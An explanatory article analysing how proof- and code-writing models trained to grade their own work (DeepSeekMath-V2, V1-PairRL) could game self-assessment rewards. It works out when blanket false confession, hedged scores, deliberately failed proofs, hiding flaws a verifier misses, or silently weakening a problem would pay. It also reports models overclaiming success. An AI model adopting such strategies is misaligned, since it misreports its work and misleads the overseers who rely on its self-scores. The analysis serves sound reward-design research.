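# How Proof-Writing Models Can Exploit Rewards for Judging Their Own Proofs

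## Why proof-writing models are paid to judge their own work

A proof-writing model is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a mix of ordinary language and formulas. Some developers also train such a model to grade its own proofs. The model (the *proof generator*) writes a proof, then a critique of it (the *self-analysis*), and finally a *self-score*: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A second model, the *verifier*, scores the same proof, and the generator earns part of its reward when the two scores agree. The main example is a model from the company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

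Developers add this *self-assessment reward* because they want a model that reports when its proof has failed. But the model can learn to agree with a grader without learning to be honest.

### From answer keys to verifiers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key. According to Shao and colleagues, this took language models from poor to near-perfect results within a year on contests such as AIME, an American mathematics competition.

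Checking only the final answer does not work for proofs. A student who "simplifies" 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, and a program that checks only the answer would reward the invalid method. Many proof problems also have no final answer to check. If the task is to show that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, and every attempt ends with it, whether or not the proof is valid. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly excluded true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from *AdvancedMathBench*, a collection of university-level proof problems, because a model can pass them by guessing.

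A small program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but somebody first has to define the mathematical objects in Lean. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model work on open conjectures in geometric analysis and put its solutions into Lean. For some of the harder ones, they had to assume geometric facts as hypotheses because Lean's mathematical library lacks the theory behind them. Training a model on proofs in ordinary prose still requires a grader that can read prose.

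To build a verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample with 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it, rewarding it more the closer its score came to the experts'. But the verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and making up the faults. So they trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the faults in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as the meta-verifier graded them, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's score for a proof then became the generator's *proof reward*, and no answer key was needed.

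Language models that grade proofs still make mistakes, and they tend to be too generous. Kong and colleagues gave a range of models 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already judged. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. The best rejection rate was 56% when a rejection counted only if the model also explained the error properly. Special training helps. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on expert annotations and had it accept a proof only if eight separate readings all accepted it. This verifier clearly beat GPT-5.5. Even so, a generator trained against a verifier is being graded by a model that still makes mistakes.

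### What GRPO reinforces

Shao and colleagues trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the generator writes four proofs of one theorem and the verifier scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.5, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.35.

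| Proof | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Push on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

Training moves the model towards whatever produced proof A and away from whatever produced proof D.

When a theorem is too hard for the model, all four proofs score 0. Every reward then equals the average, and the model learns nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that this is true of any group with identical rewards. A small self-assessment reward changes this. Say an answer earns 0.2 if its self-score matches the verifier's, and one of the four answers ends with a self-score of 0 while the other three end with a 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. After the subtraction and the division, the answer with the self-score of 0 gets a push of +1.73, which is more than the correct proof got in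 the table. The size of the bonus hardly matters, because the division cancels it; 0.02 would have the same effect. Some later versions of GRPO skip the division, and then the push is only +0.15. Either way, the self-assessment reward is all the model can learn from on problems it cannot solve.

That is roughly what the designers want, but a model that reports a flaw every time would have earned the same 0.2 as one that had found the flaw.

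GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, a model improved from 5% to 72% on a set of competition problems even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With clean rewards, it reached 76%. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained "python", and the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards.

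### Generators that called every proof correct

Shao and colleagues introduced self-grading because their generator, when asked to write a proof and grade it in one go, tended to claim that the proof was correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They give no figure for how often this happened, although they found that the generator could repair a proof when the verifier supplied the criticism. The behavior is not surprising, because a reward for the proof alone doesn't depend on the self-score, so it gives the model no reason to look for flaws.

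Other researchers have found the same bias. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training one model both to write code and to judge it, cites earlier work in which models tended to accept their own wrong answers. It also reports that a small model wrote sixteen solutions to one programming problem, four of them correct, and gave twelve of the sixteen a score of ten out of ten. In competition mathematics, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes how, when copies of one model act as solver and grader, the grader can end up accepting a deeply flawed solution almost completely.

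Newer models are better at admitting that they can't solve a problem if they have a way to say so. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and allowed it to answer "unresolved", which it did for 118 of them. Stronger models then tried those 118, and 75 remained unresolved. Of the 125 resolutions the models offered, 84% passed review by a fresh instance of the same model. Such a reviewer probably misses some of the same errors as the model that wrote the proof, so the share that is actually correct may be lower.

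Models still greatly overestimate their chances before they attempt a proof. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to forecast its chances of solving open conjectures that it had picked itself. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. The forecasts were much too high, but they still carried information about which problems it would solve. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Because the model made these forecasts before any proof existed, they do not show how well it would grade a finished proof.

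For self-scores, that information has practical uses. Shao and colleagues used the self-score to decide when to stop revising: the generator rewrote its proof until it gave itself a 1 or had produced eight versions. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 Olympiad they ran 32 such chains per problem and let the self-scores pick the best proof. The picks scored well above the average chain. (The judge was their own verifier, and training had rewarded the generator for matching a verifier's scores, so this is firmer evidence of agreement than of correct mathematics.)

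The self-score also warns the reader about flaws in a proof. Shao and colleagues report that on contest problems the system did not fully solve, the generator typically pointed out the real problems in its proof. A mathematician can build on a failed proof that comes with a correct list of its gaps, but could waste a day on the same proof if the model had given it a score of 1.

Shao and colleagues wrote this preference into the prompt. They ranked a wrong solution falsely claimed to be correct as the worst possible response, below a wrong solution whose errors are faithfully identified. They also warned the model, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", though how often cheating is caught and penalized depends on the verifier.

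### Reward hacking and degenerate strategies

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent discovering "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". An agent can do this without breaking the scoring rules if the rules fail to capture what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits that target a reward or a measurement, and treats them as closely related to "specification gaming", the broader behavior of following an instruction literally without fulfilling its purpose.

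*QED* (2026), which describes a system for working on open problems, reports that models changed the problem without saying so, for instance by strengthening an assumption, and then proved the easier statement as if it were the original. This substitution is hard to catch because the proof itself may be flawless.

In self-grading, a *degenerate strategy* is a way of earning the self-assessment reward without better proofs or more informative self-scores. For example, if the verifier gives 0 to nine proofs out of ten, a generator that always gives itself 0 agrees with the verifier nine times out of ten. Its self-scores are uninformative because the good proof gets the same score as the bad ones.

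The generator can exploit the reward for judging its own proofs in four ways. It can confess a serious flaw in every proof, which is a *false confession* whenever the proof is correct. It can hedge by giving every proof a middle score, so that it is never far wrong. Proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the highest average reward when it reports its true probability, are the classical tool for this problem. The generator can also write proofs that are easy to grade, at the extreme an empty or obviously wrong one. Or it can echo the verifier by writing the kind of critique that the verifier is known to score highly, whether or not the critique identifies what is wrong with the proof.

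The evidence for these strategies varies widely. Researchers have watched some of them develop in training and measured the result. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models to classify programs as correct or buggy. When a bug report on a faulty program earned, on average, three times the reward of the verdict "correct", both models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. Researchers have reported other strategies without giving data. Singh and colleagues describe hedging and deliberately empty output as ways their kind of training collapses, and they built guards against both, but they do not say how often either occurred. The models in both papers were trained on code. For proofs, much of the evidence comes from calculating what a given strategy would earn under the reward formula that Shao and colleagues published.

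Such a calculation can show that a strategy earns more reward, but not whether a model will find it. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces occasionally. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The models in training began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

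## The DeepSeekMath-V2 reward and what each strategy earns under it

In November 2025, Shao and colleagues published the formula that DeepSeek used to reward its proof generator. The formula is simple enough that we can calculate by hand what an honest self-score earns and what a generator would earn by always reporting a flaw.

### The formula

Call the verifier's score for a proof s, the generator's self-score s′ and the meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis R_meta. Each can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

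R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

The proof reward, R_Y, is the verifier's score s. The self-assessment reward, R_Z, is the agreement between s and the self-score, multiplied by R_meta. Agreement is 1 if the two scores are identical, 0.5 if they are one step apart and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. Because of R_meta, a matching self-score earns nothing if the critique behind it is worthless. R_format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't, so an answer that breaks off before the self-score earns nothing, however good the proof.

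Suppose the verifier and the generator both give a proof 0, but one of the two faults in the self-analysis is made up. The meta-verifier gives the self-analysis 0.5, so the answer earns 0.24 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.12.

DeepSeek first used the meta-verifier to stop the verifier from inventing faults. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score for each critique. After this training, the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before, and the meta-verifier gave its critiques higher scores. Because the verifier was rewarded for raising those scores, some of the gain may come from critiques that score higher without being better.

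Under the meta-verifier's written rubric, a critique gets 0 if all the faults it names are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are right, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults. The rubric doesn't cover praise for the proof. A critique that names no faults passes "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof, and only a mismatch between the scores can then lower its reward.

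The graders also change during training. In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier and then initialized the generator from it. To get new training data for the verifier, Shao and colleagues had it read each new proof several times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed readings supported, or a 1 if no reading turned up a confirmed fault. Proofs that fitted neither rule went to human experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure. If every reading misses a proof's flaw, the proof enters the data as correct, and the next verifier may learn to accept that flaw.

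### What blanket confession earns

As Shao and colleagues expected, the formula rewards admitting errors more than falsely claiming success, and it gives the highest reward for a correct proof that the generator recognizes as correct. The table shows what an answer earns for each pair of scores if its layout is right and the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-analysis.

| Verifier's score | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
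|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the generator does best by matching the verifier's score, but it can match that score on average without reading the proof. Shao and colleagues do not calculate what a degenerate strategy would earn, so the arithmetic below applies their formula but is not their result. This arithmetic is based on the assumptions that the verifier gives every correct proof 1 and every other proof 0, and that the generator always names a real fault when it admits that a wrong proof is wrong.

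Suppose a share p of the generator's proofs is correct. If it always confesses to a fatal flaw, it earns 0.76 for each correct proof and 0.24 for each wrong one, which averages 0.24 + 0.52p. If it always claims success, it earns 1 for each correct proof and nothing for the others, which averages p. Confessing therefore earns more whenever p is below one half. (Always giving 0.5 earns exactly the average of the two.)

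Changing the weights would not move this break-even point. Both strategies earn the same proof reward, but blanket confession earns the self-assessment reward on wrong proofs, while blanket claims of success earn it on correct ones. Lowering the self-assessment weight from 0.24 to 0.05 would reduce the gain from blanket confession, but it would still earn more than blanket claims of success on any problem that the generator usually fails. Proofs with a score of 0.5 don't affect the comparison, since both strategies earn 0.50 on them.

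| Strategy | Formula | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try, then grade accurately | 0.24 + 0.76p | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Try, then always confess | 0.24 + 0.52p | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Try, then always claim success | p | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fail on purpose and confess | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Accurate grading always earns the most, but its advantage is small on hard problems. At a success rate of 5%, a model that grades its proofs accurately averages 0.278, and one that calls every proof wrong averages 0.266. The second model loses only 0.24 on the one proof in twenty that is correct.

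A generator could also do quite well by judging only the problem. If it reports that its proof is wrong whenever the problem looks hard and correct whenever the problem looks easy, its reward falls short of an accurate grader's by 0.24 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most 0.12. A reader could learn something about the theorem's difficulty from these self-scores, but nothing about the particular proof.

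On the problems DeepSeek cares about most, always confessing earns more than always claiming success. Shao and colleagues' own verifier gave the finished model's first attempts an average score of 0.15 on the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. If all of those scores had been 0 or 1, always confessing would have earned about 0.32, always claiming success 0.15 and accurate grading 0.35. On easier problems, at the level of the Chinese national high school league, average scores ranged from 0.47 in combinatorics to 0.60 in algebra, close to the point where confessing and claiming success earn the same. Success rates during training, when the reward matters, are unpublished.

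### When failing on purpose pays

A generator could write an obviously wrong proof and then accurately describe its fault. The verifier and the generator both score the proof 0, and the meta-verifier confirms that the fault is real, so the answer earns 0.24 every time.

Under the assumptions so far, confessing without seriously attempting the proof is never the best strategy. Even a generator that always confesses earns 0.52p more by making a serious attempt. The 0.52 is the proof weight minus the self-assessment weight, so trying earns more as long as the proof weight is larger. If DeepSeek had swapped the weights, a generator that always confesses would earn 0.76 − 0.52p, which falls as more of its proofs are correct. A generator that grades its proofs accurately would still gain from trying, but one that cannot yet do so would have a reason to stop trying.

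Unlike a deliberate failure, a serious attempt also risks running out of space before the self-score, which would earn it nothing. Full proofs of olympiad problems are long, and Shao and colleagues report that models often cannot write a complete and rigorous one in a single attempt within their limit of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In their tests, the generator usually still got as far as admitting that the proof was invalid. They don't report how often attempts in training ran out of space before the self-score.

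If 10% of serious attempts ran over the length limit and short, deliberately wrong ones never did, a blanket confessor that tries would average 0.9 × (0.24 + 0.52p), which is less than 0.24 when p is below about 5%. For an accurate grader, the threshold would be about 3.5%. If 30% of serious attempts ran over, the thresholds would rise to about 20% and 14%.

Subtle errors have a similar effect. A generator can locate an error it planted, but may miss one in a serious attempt. If it identifies a real fault in only 80% of its failed serious attempts, and its confessions about the other 20% earn nothing, then blanket confession after a serious attempt earns less than 0.24 when p is under about 8%, even without a length limit.

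So deliberate failure is attractive only on problems that the generator almost never solves. But training needs serious attempts on those problems, because GRPO can reinforce a rare correct proof only if the generator writes one.

### What the meta-verifier can penalize

The meta-verifier checks whether a fault exists, but it makes no difference to the plainest kind of false confession, in which the generator gives a correct proof 0. The two scores are then at opposite ends of the scale, so the self-assessment reward is already zero and the meta-verifier cannot lower it. The generator still gets the 0.76 for the proof.

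The meta-verifier does change the reward for a milder false confession. A generator that invents a small gap in a correct proof and scores the proof 0.5 would earn 0.88 based on the scores alone. If the meta-verifier detects that the gap doesn't exist, the reward falls to 0.76.

The meta-verifier score matters most for wrong proofs. Without it, a generator could attach the same vague complaint to every proof and collect 0.24 whenever the proof was wrong. The generator must instead identify an actual fault to earn that reward. If its confessions about wrong proofs earn an average meta-verifier score of m, always confessing beats always claiming success only when p, the probability that a proof is correct, is below m/(1 + m). This threshold remains one half if the confessions are always sound, but falls to one third if their average score is 0.5.

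This makes blanket confession harder, but perhaps not much harder for a generator that starts out as a trained verifier. If its confessions were as good as the verifier's critiques, which score 0.96 on average, the threshold would be 49%.

The meta-verifier cannot penalize a generator for confessing to a deliberate failure, because the confession is true. It also has little reason to penalize a generator for pointing out a trivial omission in a correct proof, since almost every proof leaves out some detail and the proof rubric allows a score of 0.5 when "some details" are missing. If the verifier did not deduct for the omission, the generator earns 0.88, compared with 1.00 for recognizing the proof as correct, so the formula discourages such complaints only slightly.

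The meta-verifier does not penalize omitted flaws either. It gives full marks to a self-analysis that calls a wrong proof flawless, and only disagreement with the verifier lowers the reward. If the verifier misses the flaw, the generator earns the full 1.00 for omitting it and 0.76 for reporting it.

If a generator finds a flaw it can't repair, reporting the flaw earns more than hiding it only when q, the verifier's chance of catching it, is above one half. Against a grader like Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, hiding flaws would usually earn more. DeepSeek trained its own verifier for the task, and it may do much better, but a generator would still earn more by hiding any flaw that this verifier is likely to miss.

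### When every proof in a group fails

GRPO compares the rewards of answers in the same group, which the averages above do not show. When every proof in a group gets 0, those rewards differ only because of the self-analyses.

Take four wrong proofs of one theorem, with different self-analyses.

| Self-analysis | Reward | Reward minus average | After division by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
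| Self-score 0, names the real flaw | 0.24 | +0.15 | +1.51 |
| Self-score 0, one real flaw and one invented | 0.12 | +0.03 | +0.30 |
| Self-score 0, only invented flaws | 0 | −0.09 | −0.90 |
| Self-score 1, no flaws | 0 | −0.09 | −0.90 |

The ranking is sensible because training moves the generator towards an accurate diagnosis and away from both fabrication and false claims of success. The size of the push depends on the division by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one correct proof recognized as correct, one wrong proof with a sound confession, and two wrong proofs that claim success, the best answer gets +0.69 before the division and +1.68 after it. The best answer on the unsolved problem gets about a fifth of the correct proof's push without the division, but nearly the same push with it, however small the weight.

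Shao and colleagues do not state whether they kept the division for DeepSeekMath-V2, so either calculation could apply.

Once all four answers carry a self-score of 0 and a sound critique, they all earn 0.24 and the generator gets no further training signal from the group. But the meta-verifier is a language model and will sometimes misjudge a critique. If it gives one of four equally good critiques 0.5, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation then gives the misjudged answer an advantage of −1.73. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise when rewards are noisy and close together. In experiments with a learned reward model, leaving out the division gave better and more varied answers.

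A generator that learns to confess errors in its proofs can also do so when a proof is correct. If it confesses every time and one of four proofs is correct, the rewards are 0.76, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. After normalization within the group, the correct proof has an advantage of +1.73. In the original GRPO, defined in *DeepSeekMath*, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the false confession along with the proof. If the generator sometimes recognizes a correct proof, that answer earns 1.00 and gets a larger advantage, so accurate recognition should replace false confession over many groups. If it never does, training has no such answer to reinforce.

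Small secondary rewards have also become decisive in this way outside proof training, with very different results. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on 30 competition problems without an answer key. An answer earned 1 if it agreed with the majority and −1 if it didn't, adjusted by up to 0.05 in either direction based on features of the model's confidence as it wrote. They show that when all answers to a problem agree, only the adjustment separates them, and its weight approximately cancels. This did no harm, and with the better of their two adjustments, average accuracy over four benchmarks was about two percentage points higher than with the majority reward alone.

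*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a collapse in an experiment where models carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The models earned a large reward for completing the task and a small one, weighted 0.1, for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Like self-scores, these predictions were statements that a grader could check and that a model could make easier to get right by changing its own behavior.

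On hard tasks, all attempts in a group often failed, so only the prediction reward separated them. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Eventually their predictions were perfect, but they used all 50 steps of every attempt and completed no tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1.0% success over its last six evaluations, compared with 49.5% for the same model trained without the prediction reward. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success was 51.6%. Reducing the weight tenfold while keeping the division did not help.

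If DeepSeek's design divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, it has both ingredients of the collapse in Wang's experiment: groups in which every attempt fails, and a secondary reward that the generator can earn without succeeding. There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect on proofs. First, Wang's software pooled the individual steps of all attempts in a group, up to 200 steps, which allowed normalized advantages of 5 to 9. With one reward per answer and four answers in a group, the advantage cannot exceed 1.73. Second, a deliberately bad proof earns no more than a serious attempt that fails and has an equally good self-evaluation, whereas Wang's agents collected more prediction reward the less they explored. Wang's experiment shows that giving the secondary reward a small weight does not prevent collapse, but it doesn't show that a proof generator would collapse.

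The obvious remedies do not suit self-grading well. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proposes giving a secondary reward for short answers only when the answer is correct, so that the reward no longer favors short answers in groups where every attempt fails. Restricting DeepSeek's self-assessment reward to correct proofs would defeat its purpose, which is to make the generator honest about failed ones. Wang also tried discarding groups in which every attempt failed. This prevented the collapse but left success at 39.6%, and in proof training it would remove most of the examples that teach the model to admit failure.

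Leaving out the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, reports tests in which a small model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With the division, 76% of its outputs had the right format after training. Without it, the average over five runs was 0%, although the model's accuracy was nearly the same. A proof generator trained without the division might similarly learn to write proofs but neglect the self-score.

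### What DeepSeek's results show about the self-scores

The best published evidence that DeepSeek's generator did not end up calling every proof flawed comes from the test on the olympiad shortlist, which used the generator's self-scores to pick one of 32 proofs for each problem. Shao and colleagues report that with a single attempt per chain, the average proof scored 0.15 and the picked proofs averaged 0.26. When each chain could go through up to eight versions, the figures were 0.27 and 0.42.

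If the generator had given all its proofs the same score, the picks would have been random and scored no better than average. The same would have been true if it had judged only the problem's difficulty, because all 32 candidate proofs were for the same problem. So the self-scores carried information about the quality of individual proofs, at least as the verifier judged it.

The test is much less sensitive to occasional false confessions than to false claims of success. Suppose that 5 of the 32 proofs are correct. If the generator falsely confesses to a flaw in half of its correct proofs, the chance that it rejects all five is only 1 in 32, so it would nearly always have a correct proof left to pick. If it instead recognized all five correct proofs but also gave 10% of the 27 wrong ones a score of 1, there would be about three wrong proofs among the candidates and roughly a third of its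 picks would be bad. The generator could therefore do well on this test even if it often confessed falsely. Shao and colleagues also don't report how well the verifier would have picked from the same 32 proofs, which would have shown how many good ones the self-scores missed.

Human experts graded the proofs from a procedure that used more compute. Shao and colleagues first had the model write 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. The model then revised the highest-scoring proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. This produced complete solutions to four of the six problems of the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth, in addition to the five olympiad problems from 2025. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, the model scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

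DeepSeek's experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. A chart in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* shows that the model scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, where Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7%.

A generator that had learned to fail on purpose would not have produced these proofs, so the 0.24 weight evidently did not ruin the training. However, the grades provide little information about the self-scores, because the procedure chose proofs by their average score over many separate critiques, not by the score the generator gave its own proof as it finished writing. The experts also graded only the highest-scoring proofs.

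One could measure false confession directly by taking a sample of proofs that experts had found correct and counting how many the generator had marked down. Shao and colleagues publish no such count, nor do they compare their model with one trained without the self-assessment reward or with a different weight on it. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the generator's ability to grade itself came from the reward. The generator started from a model that DeepSeek had just trained to find faults in proofs, and some of that skill may have carried over. NVIDIA later left the self-assessment reward out when it trained its own olympiad system.

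## Empty answers and middling scores in the V1 code-training system

Programs are easier to grade than proofs because anyone can run them on test cases. Singh and colleagues used this in V1-PairRL, their March 2026 method in which one model writes programs and scores them in pairs. They describe two collapses, one in which the model writes empty or plainly wrong programs and another in which it gives everything a middle score. They added a remedy for each, but the rewards they published don't fully explain either collapse.

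### One model in two roles

The model writes four programs for each problem. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The same model then reads the programs two at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. Singh and colleagues call the model in this second role a verifier, but "judge" is less confusing here, because the tests decide the reward. Training maximizes

J = J_Gen + λ × J_PairVerif,

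where J_Gen is the objective for writing correct programs, J_PairVerif is the objective for rating them accurately, and the weight λ is 1.

The training software converts the judge's rating of each program to a score v between 0 and 1 and compares it with the test result y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The judge earns 1 − |v − y| for that program if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. Its reward for the pair is the average over the two programs.

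Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to a correct program and 0.3 to a wrong one. It earns 0.9 for the first and nothing for the second, because 0.3 is too far from 0, so the pair earns an average of 0.45. If it had given the wrong program 0.1, the average would have been 0.9. The paper doesn't state how ratings become scores. If ratings from 1 to 10 are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, only ratings of 1, 2, 9 and 10 can earn anything.

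The judge rates each pair only once, so training can't compare several judgments of the same pair, as GRPO would require. Instead, it subtracts the average reward across many pairs. Singh and colleagues also leave out the division by the standard deviation.

### Why the programs might turn empty

Singh and colleagues call the first collapse the "empty solution loop". Two wrong programs are easiest to judge when both are empty, and the judge gets the full reward for rating each of them 1. They say the generator then degrades in a way that makes the judge's task easier. To prevent this, they train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

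It isn't clear why the generator would learn to write empty programs. An empty program earns 0 from the tests, but so does a serious attempt with a single bug. As the paper describes the training, the judge's reward reinforces the judge's ratings, not the programs. When all four programs fail, generation training doesn't favor any of them.

Any drift towards empty programs would therefore have to be indirect, probably through the weights that the two roles share. Learning to reject bad programs might change how the model writes programs, and on problems where every attempt fails nothing would push back. (If the software also credited the programs with the judge's reward, the incentive would be direct, but the paper describes separate advantages for programs and ratings.)

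A model can also write unusable programs for reasons unrelated to the judge. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report that the model filled its programs with comments unless the prompt told it to keep its thinking out of the code. These answers hit the length limit and earned 0, and training collapsed.

The pairing rule has a more obvious effect on the judge. Without the rule, a judge that rates every program 1 earns 0.95 on problems the model solves 5% of the time, without reading any of the programs. With the rule, it earns 0.49, because about half of the programs it sees are correct.

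But the opposite habit, rating every program 10, now earns slightly more reward. If p is the share of programs that are correct and the software draws pairs at random from those the rule allows, then 1/(2 − p) of the programs in those pairs are correct. A judge that rates everything 10 earns exactly that share, which is at least one half.

| Success rate on a problem | Chance that all four programs fail | Judge's reward for rating everything 10 |
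|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 41% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.67 |
| 80% | under 1% | 0.83 |

The middle column shows the rule's drawback, which is that the judge gets no training from a problem when all four programs fail, because no pair qualifies. On problems with a 5% success rate, this happens about four times out of five.

The judge also never trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong. If it later has to pick the best of sixteen programs and only one is correct, 105 of the 120 possible pairs contain two wrong programs. This gap in training may do little harm when the judge only has to pick a winner, since it hardly matters which of two wrong programs ranks higher. It would matter much more if the model had to warn a user that every attempt had failed.

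### Why the scores might settle in the middle

The second collapse is the "safe bet". Singh and colleagues say that without the 0.2 threshold, the judge learns to give every program a score such as 0.5, which is never very wrong but doesn't distinguish good programs from bad ones. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 gets no reward.

The trouble with this diagnosis is that a safe bet doesn't earn more on average. Let c be the probability that a program is correct, given what the judge can see in it. Without the threshold, a score of v earns

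c × v + (1 − c) × (1 − v)

on average. A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, a score of 1 earns c and a score of 0 earns 1 − c. One of the last two is at least 0.5 whatever c is. A middle score therefore beats committing only if the judge's commitments are wrong more often than a coin flip. Playing safe does reduce the variation in the reward, but training of this kind follows the average and doesn't penalize variation.

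| Chance that the program is correct | Score 1, with or without threshold | Score equal to that chance, no threshold | Same score, with threshold | Score 0.5, no threshold | Score 0.5, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0 |

The table also shows that the threshold gives the judge a stronger incentive to overstate its confidence. Neither rule is a proper scoring rule, so a judge that is 60% sure does best to report certainty under both. Reporting an honest 0.6 instead lowers its expected reward by only 0.08 without the threshold, but by the whole 0.60 with it. A user who sees a rating of 10 therefore cannot tell whether the judge was nearly certain or barely leaning that way.

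Middle scores could also arise because the judge is worse than a coin flip on some problems. Singh and colleagues give an example in which an untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small model they later trained, wrote sixteen programs, one of them correct, and rated all sixteen 10. Under the linear reward, those ratings would earn 1/16, or about 0.06, while scoring every program 0.5 would earn 0.50. A judge that starts out this generous would gain from giving middle scores on hard problems. It would gain even more from rejecting everything, but it could get stuck at middle scores if it hardly ever gives a rating of 1.

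This explanation works less well once the pairing rule applies. In a pair with one correct and one wrong program, the judge earns 0.5 for giving both a 10, the same as for giving both middle scores. It earns less than 0.5 only if it scores the wrong program higher than the correct one.

A judge that cannot tell the two programs apart earns 0.5 on average whatever scores it gives, so small influences such as the prompt could affect which scores it gives. The prompt defines a rating of 5 as "borderline", so a model that followed the instructions would give a 5 when in doubt. The model would be reporting its uncertainty honestly, and the threshold would make it guess instead.

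Dividing by the standard deviation can distort a model's stated probabilities, but V1-PairRL leaves this step out, so it is not the cause here. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division makes GRPO push models towards overconfident predictions, and that the training signal is roughly unbiased without it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, shows that the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

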